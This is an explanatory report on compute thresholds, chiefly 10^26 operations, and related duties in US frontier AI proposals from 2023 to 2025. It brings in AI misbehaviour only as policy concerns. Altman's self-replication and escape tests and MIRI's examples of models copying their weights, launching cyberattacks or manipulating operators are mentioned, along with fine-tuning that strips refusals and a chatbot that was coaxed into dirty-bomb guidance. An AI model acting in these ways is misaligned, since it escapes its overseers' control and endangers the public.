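# Compute thresholds and tiers in proposed US federal frontier AI legislation, 2023 to 2025

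## What is a compute threshold, and where did 10^26 operations come from?

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies to an artificial intelligence model. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train the model. During training, they process a very large body of text, images or other data and adjust the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions.

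Between 2023 and 2025, US senators and advocacy groups proposed several federal laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The compute threshold they chose most often was 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. Depending on the proposal, a developer above the threshold would have had to report to the government, submit the model for testing, or obtain a licence. The congressional proposals that used compute set a single threshold, and only organisations outside Congress proposed several tiers with different duties for each. None of the proposals became law, but the 10^26 figure had legal force under an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked fifteen months later.

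### A total, not a speed

An operation is one arithmetic step, such as a single addition or multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, so people in the field count floating-point operations, or FLOP. The total FLOP for a job is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip runs. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with the NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago. It can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, it would complete about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

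Reporters have confused total operations with operations per second. CIO Dive, covering the executive order, gave the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, and an Associated Press story that KSL published as *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* (2024) referred to 100 septillion calculations "each second". Performing 10^26 operations per second would take about 50 billion of NVIDIA's H100 chips, the generation after the A100, running at full speed. A developer can reach a total of 10^26 operations in a few weeks with a tiny fraction of that hardware.

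### Working out the number for a given model

For language models of the standard design, engineers estimate the total from two quantities that a developer settles before training begins:

C = 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is training compute, N is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments the model reads during training). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations and so adds four. The formula ignores some smaller terms. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N should count only the parameters in use.

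Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations, a little over a third of the threshold. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 with the same number of parameters. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would exceed the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

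How long such a run takes depends on the chips and on how well the developer keeps them busy. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, calculated the time for H100 chips in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He assumed low-precision (8-bit) arithmetic, at which each chip can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and 40 per cent utilisation, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Each chip then does 2.88 × 10^18 useful operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take 34.7 million chip-hours, or about two weeks (347 hours) on 100,000 chips. With 16-bit arithmetic, which halves the chip's speed, the same run takes about a month.

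Clark estimated that a run of 10^26 operations would cost $69 million at $2 per chip-hour, or about $104 million after adding 50% for crashes and false starts. A run of 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", would cost a tenth as much. Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on a single run by early 2024, but many had spent $10 million.

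### Why lawmakers would count operations at all

Legislators worry about dangerous capability, and compute is at best a proxy for it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025), from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, makes the fullest legal argument for using compute anyway and sets out the properties that make it attractive as a legal trigger.

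Pistillo and colleagues start from what researchers call a scaling law: as developers increase training compute, along with data and parameters, a model's prediction errors fall along a fairly smooth curve. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then climbed well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to how the tests are scored. Pistillo and colleagues reply that pass-or-fail measures are often the ones that matter, and they argue that the jumps give regulators a reason to scrutinize the largest models, whose abilities even their developers may not have discovered.

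The other arguments for a compute threshold are administrative. Compute is a quantity, so a developer and a regulator can in principle arrive at the same figure. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, which gives outsiders some way to check that figure. A developer cannot easily reduce it without making a weaker model. Because 10^26 operations cost tens of millions of dollars, a threshold at that level leaves out universities, small companies and individual researchers without the need for a separate exemption, at least until computing gets cheaper.

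Compute is the obvious trigger for a law that requires a license before training starts, mainly because it can be calculated by then. A developer knows N and D in advance and can tell, before spending the money, whether a planned model will cross the threshold. Capability tests cannot be run until there is a model to test. Pistillo and colleagues add that such tests lack common standards, that different evaluators can reach different answers about the same model, and that a developer might train a model to do badly on them.

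Only the first of these arguments concerns danger. The others would apply equally to any quantity that was easy to count, even one that had little to do with risk. Critics dispute how closely compute tracks risk, and supporters partly agree with them. Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy and would use it as an initial filter. A company above the threshold would notify the government and evaluate its model, and the safeguards it must adopt would depend on the results of that evaluation rather than on the operation count. Several later proposals attached much heavier duties to crossing the threshold.

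The count is also not quite as objective as it looks, because there is no agreed standard for what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on general data, and leave out the fine-tuning that follows, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1 per cent to the total in the models of the time. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The EU's law includes everything done to enhance the model before release. The choice of definition could determine whether a law applies, but only for models close to the threshold.

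### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). It defined these by capability, as general-purpose models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Its examples were helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

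That definition would have been hard to apply to a model that did not yet exist, so until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order's reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Such specialised models can be useful to a weapon-maker at a far smaller scale than a chatbot can. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that no publicly known model then reached the general threshold, but that one appeared to meet the biological threshold.

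A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs and how it secured them, and about who held the finished model's weights (its parameters) and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too. The order defined the cluster threshold as a speed, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, which may have added to the confusion about whether 10^26 operations is a speed or a total. A cluster exactly at that limit, running at 40 per cent utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days.

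The order required companies to report to the government, but they did not need permission to train or release a model, and officials gained no power to stop them. This was partly because the order rested on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president make sure American industry can supply the national defence. Commerce relied on a provision that authorises the president to obtain information from companies, including for studies of industrial capacity. The department argued in its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would come to depend on these models, so the government had to know who was building them, how reliable they were, and whether an adversary could steal or sabotage them. Even read broadly, the power to obtain information does not allow the government to require licences, which would take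 an act of Congress.

On January 26, 2024, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified. The rule it proposed on September 11 would have made the reporting permanent. Each quarter, a company would notify the department of any training run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. After its last reportable activity, the company would confirm for seven consecutive quarters that it had nothing new to report.

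The draft also specified how to count operations. A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, the convention behind the six in C = 6 × N × D. "Training" covered any process by which a model learns from data, including fine-tuning, so Commerce's definition was closer to the European approach than to Heim and Koessler's. Cluster speeds were to be reported "without sparsity", which excludes a common source of inflated figures. Clark points out that the H100's data sheet lists nearly 4 × 10^15 operations per second, but half of that depends on a shortcut that seldom helps in training. Models trained on biological data were to have a separate survey.

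When the department published the draft, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. This is a light burden compared with training runs that cost around $100 million each, and it is a useful baseline for judging the licensing proposals.

The Commerce rule was still a draft when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. A further order directed agencies to review all actions taken under the revoked one and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. Soon afterwards, Pistillo and colleagues called the rule's fate uncertain. The White House's June 2026 order on frontier models does not include the 10^26 figure. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), it leaves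 the threshold to a classified test of cyber capabilities.

### Why 10^26?

The order's reporting section gives no reason for the figure. At the time, a senior administration official told reporters, in remarks quoted by CIO Dive, that the threshold "will not catch any system currently on the market" and looked ahead to the next generation of models. Available estimates support this. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the threshold arbitrary, lists OpenAI's GPT-4, the best-known model of 2023, at 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The threshold was the next power of ten, about 4.5 times as high. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year, so the gap amounted to a little more than one year of growth.

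The number had been circulating in Washington for some months. Jason Matheny was the president of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In testimony to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee on April 19 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), he warned of AI-designed cyberweapons and bioweapons. In his written statement, he proposed using the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs, and gave 10^27 "bit operations" as an example of large. If that unit weights each operation by the number of bits it handles, as US export rules for AI chips did in measuring speed, the figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.25 × 10^26 in 8-bit, which is already close to the eventual threshold.

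The House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) records a June 22 hearing at which Matheny again recommended that companies report large training runs. This time he used a simpler unit, giving more than 10^26 operations as his example. Four months later, the executive order used the same number, imposed the same kind of reporting requirement, and invoked the statute Matheny had named in April.

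RAND also contributed to the drafting. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, posted by the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on Section 4, which contains the threshold. Cruz was attacking the order, and he also noted that a RAND spokesperson had described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The sequence of events still makes RAND the most likely source of the figure, but this is an inference. None of these documents shows anyone at the White House taking the figure from the testimony, and others were then proposing thresholds just above the largest existing models, at 10^26 or 10^27.

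Nothing in this history ties 10^26 to a particular danger. Nobody had shown that a model becomes able to help build a weapon at that threshold rather than at a third of it or three times it. Under the order, the figure was provisional, and Commerce had to update the technical conditions regularly, which is reasonable for a rough guess. Putting the same guess in a statute is more serious because a statute is harder to change unless Congress delegates the power to change it.

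A statute is also much harder to enact. After a senator or representative introduces a bill, the chamber refers it to the committee responsible for its subject, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair decides whether to hold hearings and whether to schedule a markup, the meeting at which members amend the text and vote on it. If a majority approves, the committee reports the bill to the full chamber, where the leadership decides whether it gets floor time. In the Senate, a minority can usually block a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators agree to end debate. The other chamber must then pass identical text before the president can sign it. All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, or the sponsor must start over with a new bill. The deadline was January 3, 2025, for bills introduced in 2023 and 2024, and is January 3, 2027, for those introduced in 2025.

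## What did Congress propose in 2023 without a compute number?

Senators were discussing licences for AI developers in May 2023, more than five months before Executive Order 14110 set its reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. The licensing plan and the two bills that followed that year instead used criteria based on what a model could do, what someone used it for, or how many people used it.

### The May 2023 hearing

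On May 16, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, an IBM executive; and Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry. According to the U.S. Senate's transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked each of them for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted safety standards, including tests a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and independent audits to check that companies complied.

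Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia then asked how a law should define what it covered. Altman replied that the easiest way, though perhaps not the best, would be a compute threshold. He gave no figure and said the threshold would have to move down as developers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, which he thought would be harder to define but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, Altman suggested a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents. In his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he also asked the government to consider licensing or registration for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities".

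Marcus also supported licensing. He wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before a company offered a product to 100 million people, but he warned that heavy rules could shut out smaller competitors. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted existing regulators to concentrate on the riskiest uses of AI. Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii doubted that this approach would be enough, since people can use the same tool to write a joke or to help with election fraud. She also could not picture a workable licensing scheme. Altman told her that licensing was meant for much more powerful future systems, "not for what these models are capable of today".

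Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was sceptical of the idea. He said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that regulate them. He would rather let people who had been harmed sue the companies.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Less than four months later, Hawley endorsed both approaches. On September 8, he and the subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut, announced a short framework for a US AI law. It proposed a right for individuals to sue and a licensing system under an independent oversight body.

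Companies would have to register with that body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and would maintain a public database of models and their failures. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, which addressed part of Hawley's worry about industry control.

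The framework gave GPT-4 as its only example of a sophisticated model, so developers could not tell whether a somewhat weaker model would count. The senators also did not specify whether a company needed its licence before training a model or only before releasing it, although the condition about testing before deployment suggests the latter. CSET, a technology policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to define the key elements before anyone could license AI firms. The framework also left staffing unresolved, though Blumenthal had warned at the hearing that companies would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and scientific expertise.

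Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*. The two senators did not turn the plan into a licensing bill that year. The bill on advanced AI that they introduced in 2025 had a compute threshold.

### S. 3312 and "critical-impact" systems

Two bills from late 2023 involved no licences. The 10^26 figure was public by then, but neither bill used it.

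Senator John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312) on November 15, with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota as his lead Democratic partner. The bill's strictest duties applied to "critical-impact" systems. A system fell into this category if its actual or intended use posed a significant risk to safety or constitutional rights and involved decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect in one of three areas: collecting biometric data without consent, directly managing critical infrastructure, or criminal justice. The bill also required reports to the Commerce Department on "high-impact" systems, a milder category for decisions about access to such things as housing, jobs and credit.

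The main duties for critical-impact systems fell on the deployer, the organisation that puts a system to use, rather than on its developer. As introduced, the bill required a deployer to complete a risk assessment at least 30 days before public release and update it at least every two years. The deployer then had 90 days from completing the assessment to send Commerce a report on it. A deployer that finished the assessment on the deadline could therefore submit its report 60 days after release. Commerce could not block a release based on the report. The department would write testing standards, but companies would certify their own compliance. The maximum fine was the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction involved, and Commerce could ban a deployment only for an intentional violation.

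Developers had a smaller role. A developer supplying a critical-impact system under contract had to give the deployer certain documentation, including the sizes of the training data and the model. The deployer might be able to estimate the training compute from those two sizes, but no duty in the bill depended on the amount of compute.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, called the bill the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but criticised its definitions at length in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024). It argued that intent is hard to prove, especially for a general-purpose model. It also argued that the condition about significant risk was circular, because a company that saw no such risk in its system could conclude that it did not need an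 assessment, although the assessment was supposed to measure that risk.

The bill's definition of "significant risk" made this worse because it required the harm to be severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting all at once. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the failure of a system controlling critical infrastructure might be catastrophic but improbable, and so would not qualify. The institute asked Congress to change "and" to "or" in the definition. It also wanted the duties to cover developers, and any general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4 to count as critical-impact whatever its intended use. That last change would have added a capability test to a bill about uses, and someone would still have had to decide how to measure "more capable".

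The Senate Commerce Committee reported the bill on December 18, 2024, with a complete replacement text. By then the bill had four Republican and four Democratic sponsors. The new definition of significant risk used "or", as the institute had asked, so severe harm, long-lasting harm or a high probability of substantial harm would each be enough. The replacement text did not adopt the institute's other two requests on scope. It still defined a critical-impact organisation as a deployer and still gave general-purpose models no category of their own. The full Senate had 16 days left before the Congress ended, and the bill did not become law.

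### The AI Foundation Model Transparency Acts

The other bill was the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (H.R. 6881), which Democratic Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California introduced on December 22. They wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to write disclosure rules for foundation models, large general-purpose models that companies can adapt to many tasks. Eshoo argued that the bill would help consumers make informed decisions and give the FTC information it needed, according to Nextgov's *Bill sets transparency standards for AI models, including use of copyrighted material* (2024). Another motive was to let copyright owners use the disclosures to find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

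The bill would have covered a company if its foundation model had more than 30,000 monthly users or produced more than 100,000 outputs a month. MeriTalk reported in *House Bill Looks to Make AI Models More Transparent* that the sponsors said they wanted to protect small deployers and researchers, but these thresholds are low for a consumer product. Just over a thousand people making a hundred requests each in a month would exceed the output threshold.

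The definition of a foundation model narrowed the bill's reach considerably. Such a model generally had at least a billion parameters, and it had to meet a test of dangerous capability that Beyer and Eshoo took almost directly from the executive order. The bill therefore exempted popular models without dangerous abilities and dangerous models with few users.

The bill mentioned training compute only as a possible disclosure. The FTC would have had to "consider" requiring information on the computing power used to train and run a model, along with the model's training data sources, known limitations and results on tests in areas such as medicine and cybersecurity, but it could have left compute out. The bill did not advance past referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, the last action listed in LegiList's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*.

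Beyer tried again on March 26, 2026, this time with a Republican, Mike Lawler of New York, and a Democrat, Sara Jacobs of California. Their *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094) went to the same committee, and it will expire with the current Congress unless it passes. Dangerous capability is no longer part of the definition of a foundation model. It is now one of four tests, and a company is covered if its model meets any of them:

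- The model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could pose a significant risk to security, public health, consumer protection or civil rights, among other things.
- It has more than 10 million monthly users.
- People download it more than 10 million times a month.
- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning and other later training by the company.

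The user threshold is more than 300 times as high as in 2023, so the bill would no longer cover many small services. It would now cover a dangerous model with only a handful of users, as well as a harmless one with 20 million. The FTC would also have to require disclosure of computing power rather than just consider requiring it.

The new bill exempts any "fully open-source" model without defining the term. This undercuts the download test, since developers call many widely downloaded models open. A developer of a model like Meta's Llama, which comes with licence restrictions, would owe disclosures only if the model did not count as "fully" open.

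### How the tests would classify GPT-4

Whether GPT-4 would have been covered depends on the test and, for a capability test, on who sets the level. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework, which used GPT-4 as its example, would have covered it. Altman's version would not, since he wanted licences for systems beyond those of 2023, and the Future of Life Institute set its threshold just above GPT-4. Under the 2023 transparency bill, the FTC would have had to judge whether the model was good at dangerous tasks or could easily become so. Altman testified that GPT-4 refused more than 99 per cent of requests for disallowed content, but the bill covered dangerous models even if they had safeguards, so those refusals would not have exempted it.

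OpenAI spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 after building it, with help from outside experts. Officials could wait for such results before licensing a model's release. But Altman had also asked for licensing of development. At that stage, officials would have little evidence of a model's capabilities besides the compute used, so a capability test could become a compute test in practice.

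Under S. 3312's use test, GPT-4's classification would depend on how each organisation used it. Altman listed some of its customers: Morgan Stanley used it to search internal material for its financial advisers, Khan Academy to tutor students, and Stripe to help detect fraud. None of these is a critical-impact use. A power company that used the model to help run the electricity grid would have to carry out an assessment if this use posed a significant risk to safety. A police department would not have to, even if it used the model for criminal justice decisions, because the bill's critical-impact duties applied only to non-governmental organisations.

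This test suits a deployer, which knows what it plans to do with a system. It is much less useful to a developer planning a training run, which may not yet have any customers and cannot foresee what people will build. As an example, Marcus told the senators that a few weeks after OpenAI let ChatGPT connect to outside services, someone unconnected with the company built Auto-GPT, a program that gave such models access to source code and the internet.

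GPT-4 would almost certainly have passed the 30,000-user threshold in 2023, since the bill also counted people who used it through other companies' products. It is less clear whether it would have passed the threshold of ten million. In mid-2023 OpenAI offered GPT-4 to paying subscribers and software developers, and Altman's testimony gives no user figure. The model could have started below ten million users and crossed that threshold later without changing. Its training compute would have been well below the 10^26 threshold.

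Nobody can count users before a product exists, and the count measures a model's reach rather than its danger. A powerful model kept for internal use would have no outside users, even if someone could steal it. Of the four tests in the 2026 bill, only the compute threshold lets a developer determine with certainty before training whether a model meets it. Knowing in advance matters less for a disclosure law than for a licensing law, because a company can still publish facts about a model after it becomes popular.

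## What did the Romney group's 2024 framework and bill require above 10^26?

Executive Order 14110 only required companies above its 10^26 threshold to report to the government. In April 2024, two Republican senators, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, joined Jack Reed, a Rhode Island Democrat, and Angus King, a Maine independent, in proposing that such companies should also need a licence before releasing a model. The bill they introduced that December replaced the licence with a government power to prohibit a release.

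Romney and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had already led a hearing on AI threats in September 2023, according to the Senate homeland security committee's *Romney Leads Senate Hearing on Addressing Potential Threats Posed by AI*. Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher, told the senators that if someone built an AI system that was predictably going to kill millions of people, no part of the government had clear responsibility for dealing with it, according to KSL's *Sen. Mitt Romney says he is 'terrified about AI' at Senate hearing*.

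The four senators set out their framework in a letter of April 16, posted by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and the three colleagues leading the Senate's AI work with him. The framework dealt with the "extreme risks" that AI would help someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. The senators left disinformation, bias and job losses to other legislation.

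They acknowledged that a determined person, especially one with training, could already find much of the relevant information online. They were more worried about a single tool that would gather this information and explain it to non-experts in response to simple questions. They cited a test in which a chatbot gave instructions for building a dirty bomb. Its first answers contained widely available information, but further questions produced more precise estimates and recommendations.

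### The two-part test

The framework would have covered only models that met two conditions. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, a figure the senators took from the executive order. The model also had to be either general-purpose (broadly capable and able to do a variety of tasks) or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the senators' announcement, described the covered models as "still yet to be developed".

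The second condition would have excluded very few models, because in 2024 developers used that much computation only for general-purpose models, which met the condition. It would have excluded a very large model with a narrow, harmless purpose, such as weather forecasting.

The list of dangerous fields also had little practical effect, because specialised models had to pass the same 10^26 threshold. The senators dropped the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biological models and did not explain why, although biological weapons were one of the four risks they sought to address. The framework would therefore not have covered a genome model trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the order's threshold.

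### Duties at each stage

At the hardware stage, companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing power would have had to report big purchases or heavy use and vet their customers, particularly foreign ones.

At the development stage, a company would have had to notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards against the four risks, and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent leaks or theft of the model. The senators said only that the government "could" require progress reports.

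Before releasing the model, the developer would have needed an evaluation and a licence. Officials could have considered only whether it had sufficient safeguards against the four risks, so they could not have refused a licence because, for instance, the model was biased or gave bad medical advice.

The framework required only a notice before training and left the licensing decision until there was a finished model to evaluate. This avoided the problem of judging an untrained model, which Sam Altman's proposal to license development had raised. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends using compute only to identify the models that need closer scrutiny.

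### Licences graded by risk

The senators proposed a "tiered licensing structure" to determine how widely a developer could share its model. In their examples, a low-risk model could receive a licence for open-source release, which lets anyone download and modify it, while a riskier model could receive a licence only for vetted customers or limited public use.

Every covered model had to exceed the same 10^26 threshold, and its licence tier then depended on its assessed risk rather than its training compute. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations could have qualified for open release while one trained with 1.1 × 10^26 was restricted to vetted customers, if the first gave little help with weapons and the second gave a great deal. A model just below 10^26 would have needed no licence, regardless of its risk.

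The senators did not say how many grades there would be or how much risk each would allow. The open-source grade would have been the hardest to administer. Developers often make a model safer by fine-tuning it to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, made this point in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) and advised officials to treat a model with public weights as if it had no safety fine-tuning.

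On that advice, the same model could deserve different assessments depending on how it was released. A model that could explain how to make a pathogen but reliably refused to might be low-risk when offered through a company's website and high-risk as a download. Evaluating "sufficient safeguards" under the framework would therefore have required considering how the developer intended to release the model. A licence for open release would have been impossible to revoke in practice once people had copied the weights.

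### Who would run it

The senators listed four candidates for the oversight body:

- A new interagency committee, modelled on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for threats to national security.
- The Department of Commerce, which already contained a standards institute and the bureau that administers export controls.
- The Department of Energy, which has supercomputers, oversees the national laboratories and is used to handling nuclear secrets.
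- A new agency, on the ground that these models did not fit neatly within any existing agency's responsibilities.

The Romney group wanted the body to combine AI scientists and engineers with specialists in biological, chemical, nuclear and computer security, some of them on loan from other agencies. It would also study new risks and report on them to Congress.

### MIRI's objection and other responses

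The senators asked for comments by May 17. MIRI, which has long warned that people could lose control of very capable AI systems, called the framework "an excellent first step" but objected that it covered only misuse, such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a weapon. MIRI was also concerned about what it called model autonomy, in which a model behaves dangerously even though its users mean well. In MIRI's examples, a model might launch a cyberattack to obtain resources, copy its own weights to another computer, or manipulate its operators.

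This objection applied to the timing of the evaluation as well as its content. People outside the company usually need access to a model before they can misuse it, so an evaluation before release is early enough to address most misuse. A model that acts on its own could cause harm during training or while employees are using it internally. MIRI therefore wanted tests from training onward and security measures to prevent the model from escaping as well as from being stolen.

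MIRI admitted that testing for autonomy would be difficult. To test for misuse, evaluators can ask experts which actions would be most dangerous and then see whether the model, or a non-expert working with it, can carry them out. An autonomy test would have to establish everything a model can do, and MIRI thought the science for this did not yet exist. This is a serious problem for a licensing law, because officials would need a test to justify refusing a licence. It is a weaker objection to requiring companies to look for warning signs and report them, which the framework could have done without making autonomy a condition of the licence.

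MIRI also asked for a compute threshold that would fall as algorithms improved, and for outside audits of safety and security so that AI companies would not be "grading their own homework".

IBM continued to oppose licensing altogether. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) reports that Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, argued in June 2024 that the government should instead hold developers and users liable for the harm they cause. He also thought a large community of developers inspecting open models would find dangers better than a single company checking its own product. But liability is a weak deterrent for the harms this framework covers, because no company could pay for the damage from a successful biological attack. Releasing a model openly does help people find its flaws, but it also gives the model to anyone who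 wants to exploit them.

Schumer's group, which had received the letter, published its own plan for AI legislation in May. Roll Call found only one mention of existential risks in the plan and its accompanying material.

### From framework to bill

On December 19, 2024, the four senators and Hassan introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, acknowledged in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that this was too late for that Congress to pass it. Moran said that the sponsors had received feedback from the tech industry, the government and others. The sponsors kept the framework's compute threshold but changed many of the requirements it triggered.

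| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations, and general-purpose or intended for listed fields | Same threshold and similar fields, but the model must also be "accessible to users in the United States" |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear | The same four, plus radiological |
| Before training | Developer notifies the oversight body | No express duty to notify |
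| Evaluation | Required, but the framework does not say who carries it out | Developer uses a test that the government designs |
| Before release | Developer must obtain a licence | Government may review the model and may prohibit release |
| Grades of release | Open, limited public or vetted customers, according to risk | None |
| Oversight body | Four options | New office in the Commerce Department |
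| Penalties | None specified | Fines of up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model |

A Senate-confirmed under secretary with a background in national security would have led the new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The bill combined two of the framework's options by placing the office in the Department of Commerce and having it coordinate with eight other named bodies, including the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency. Each of those bodies would have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more.

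### Which models and developers the bill covered

The bill required that a covered model be "accessible to users in the United States". Read literally, this excluded models still in training, which normally have no users outside the company, even though the bill's main purpose was to check models before release. Other provisions show that the sponsors did not intend this exclusion. The bill counted anyone who took steps to start a training run of a covered model as its developer, and it called for safety standards during training. A court would probably have read the definition to include models that a company planned to offer in the United States.

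If a company built a model only for its own staff, the staff might have counted as users, and the company would then have had to follow the safety and security standards. It would still not have had to submit the model for review, because the bill defined deployment as giving someone access "outside the custody of the developer". A company could therefore have used a very dangerous model internally for years without triggering the review, and MIRI wanted additional tests for this situation.

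The definition of a developer was very broad and included anyone who "fine-tunes" a covered model, with no minimum amount of fine-tuning. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up spends a few hundred dollars adapting it to answer questions about tax law. The start-up would have become a covered developer and would have had to meet the same standards as the original company. It would also have had to run the government's test and notify the office before offering its version to customers. A hosting company that offered the original model unchanged would not have become a developer.

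There is a reason to cover some fine-tuners, since a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. But the bill treated that the same as teaching the model tax law. Covering both is hard to reconcile with the bill's statement that new requirements should not "bar new entrants", and it means that the high compute threshold would not have exempted small companies.

### The standards and the "baseline risk" test

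Developers of covered models would have had to follow two sets of standards and report on how they were applying them. The new office's standards would have covered red-teaming and other ways to reduce weapons-related risks during training, including the selection of training data. The federal cybersecurity agency's standards would have covered the protection of model weights and other sensitive information. Owners of very large data centres would have had to report the centres' locations, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would have had to check foreign customers.

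Before release, the developer would have had to evaluate the model with a test that the office designed. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the sponsors' announcement, called this a "take-home test". This arrangement is close to the one MIRI had warned against, although the office would design the test and could check the results.

The test would have measured whether the model increased chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks above a "baseline risk", which the bill defined as a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered frontier model. The sponsors meant this definition to address the difficulty they had acknowledged in April. Under it, a model that repeats information people can already find in a library adds little risk.

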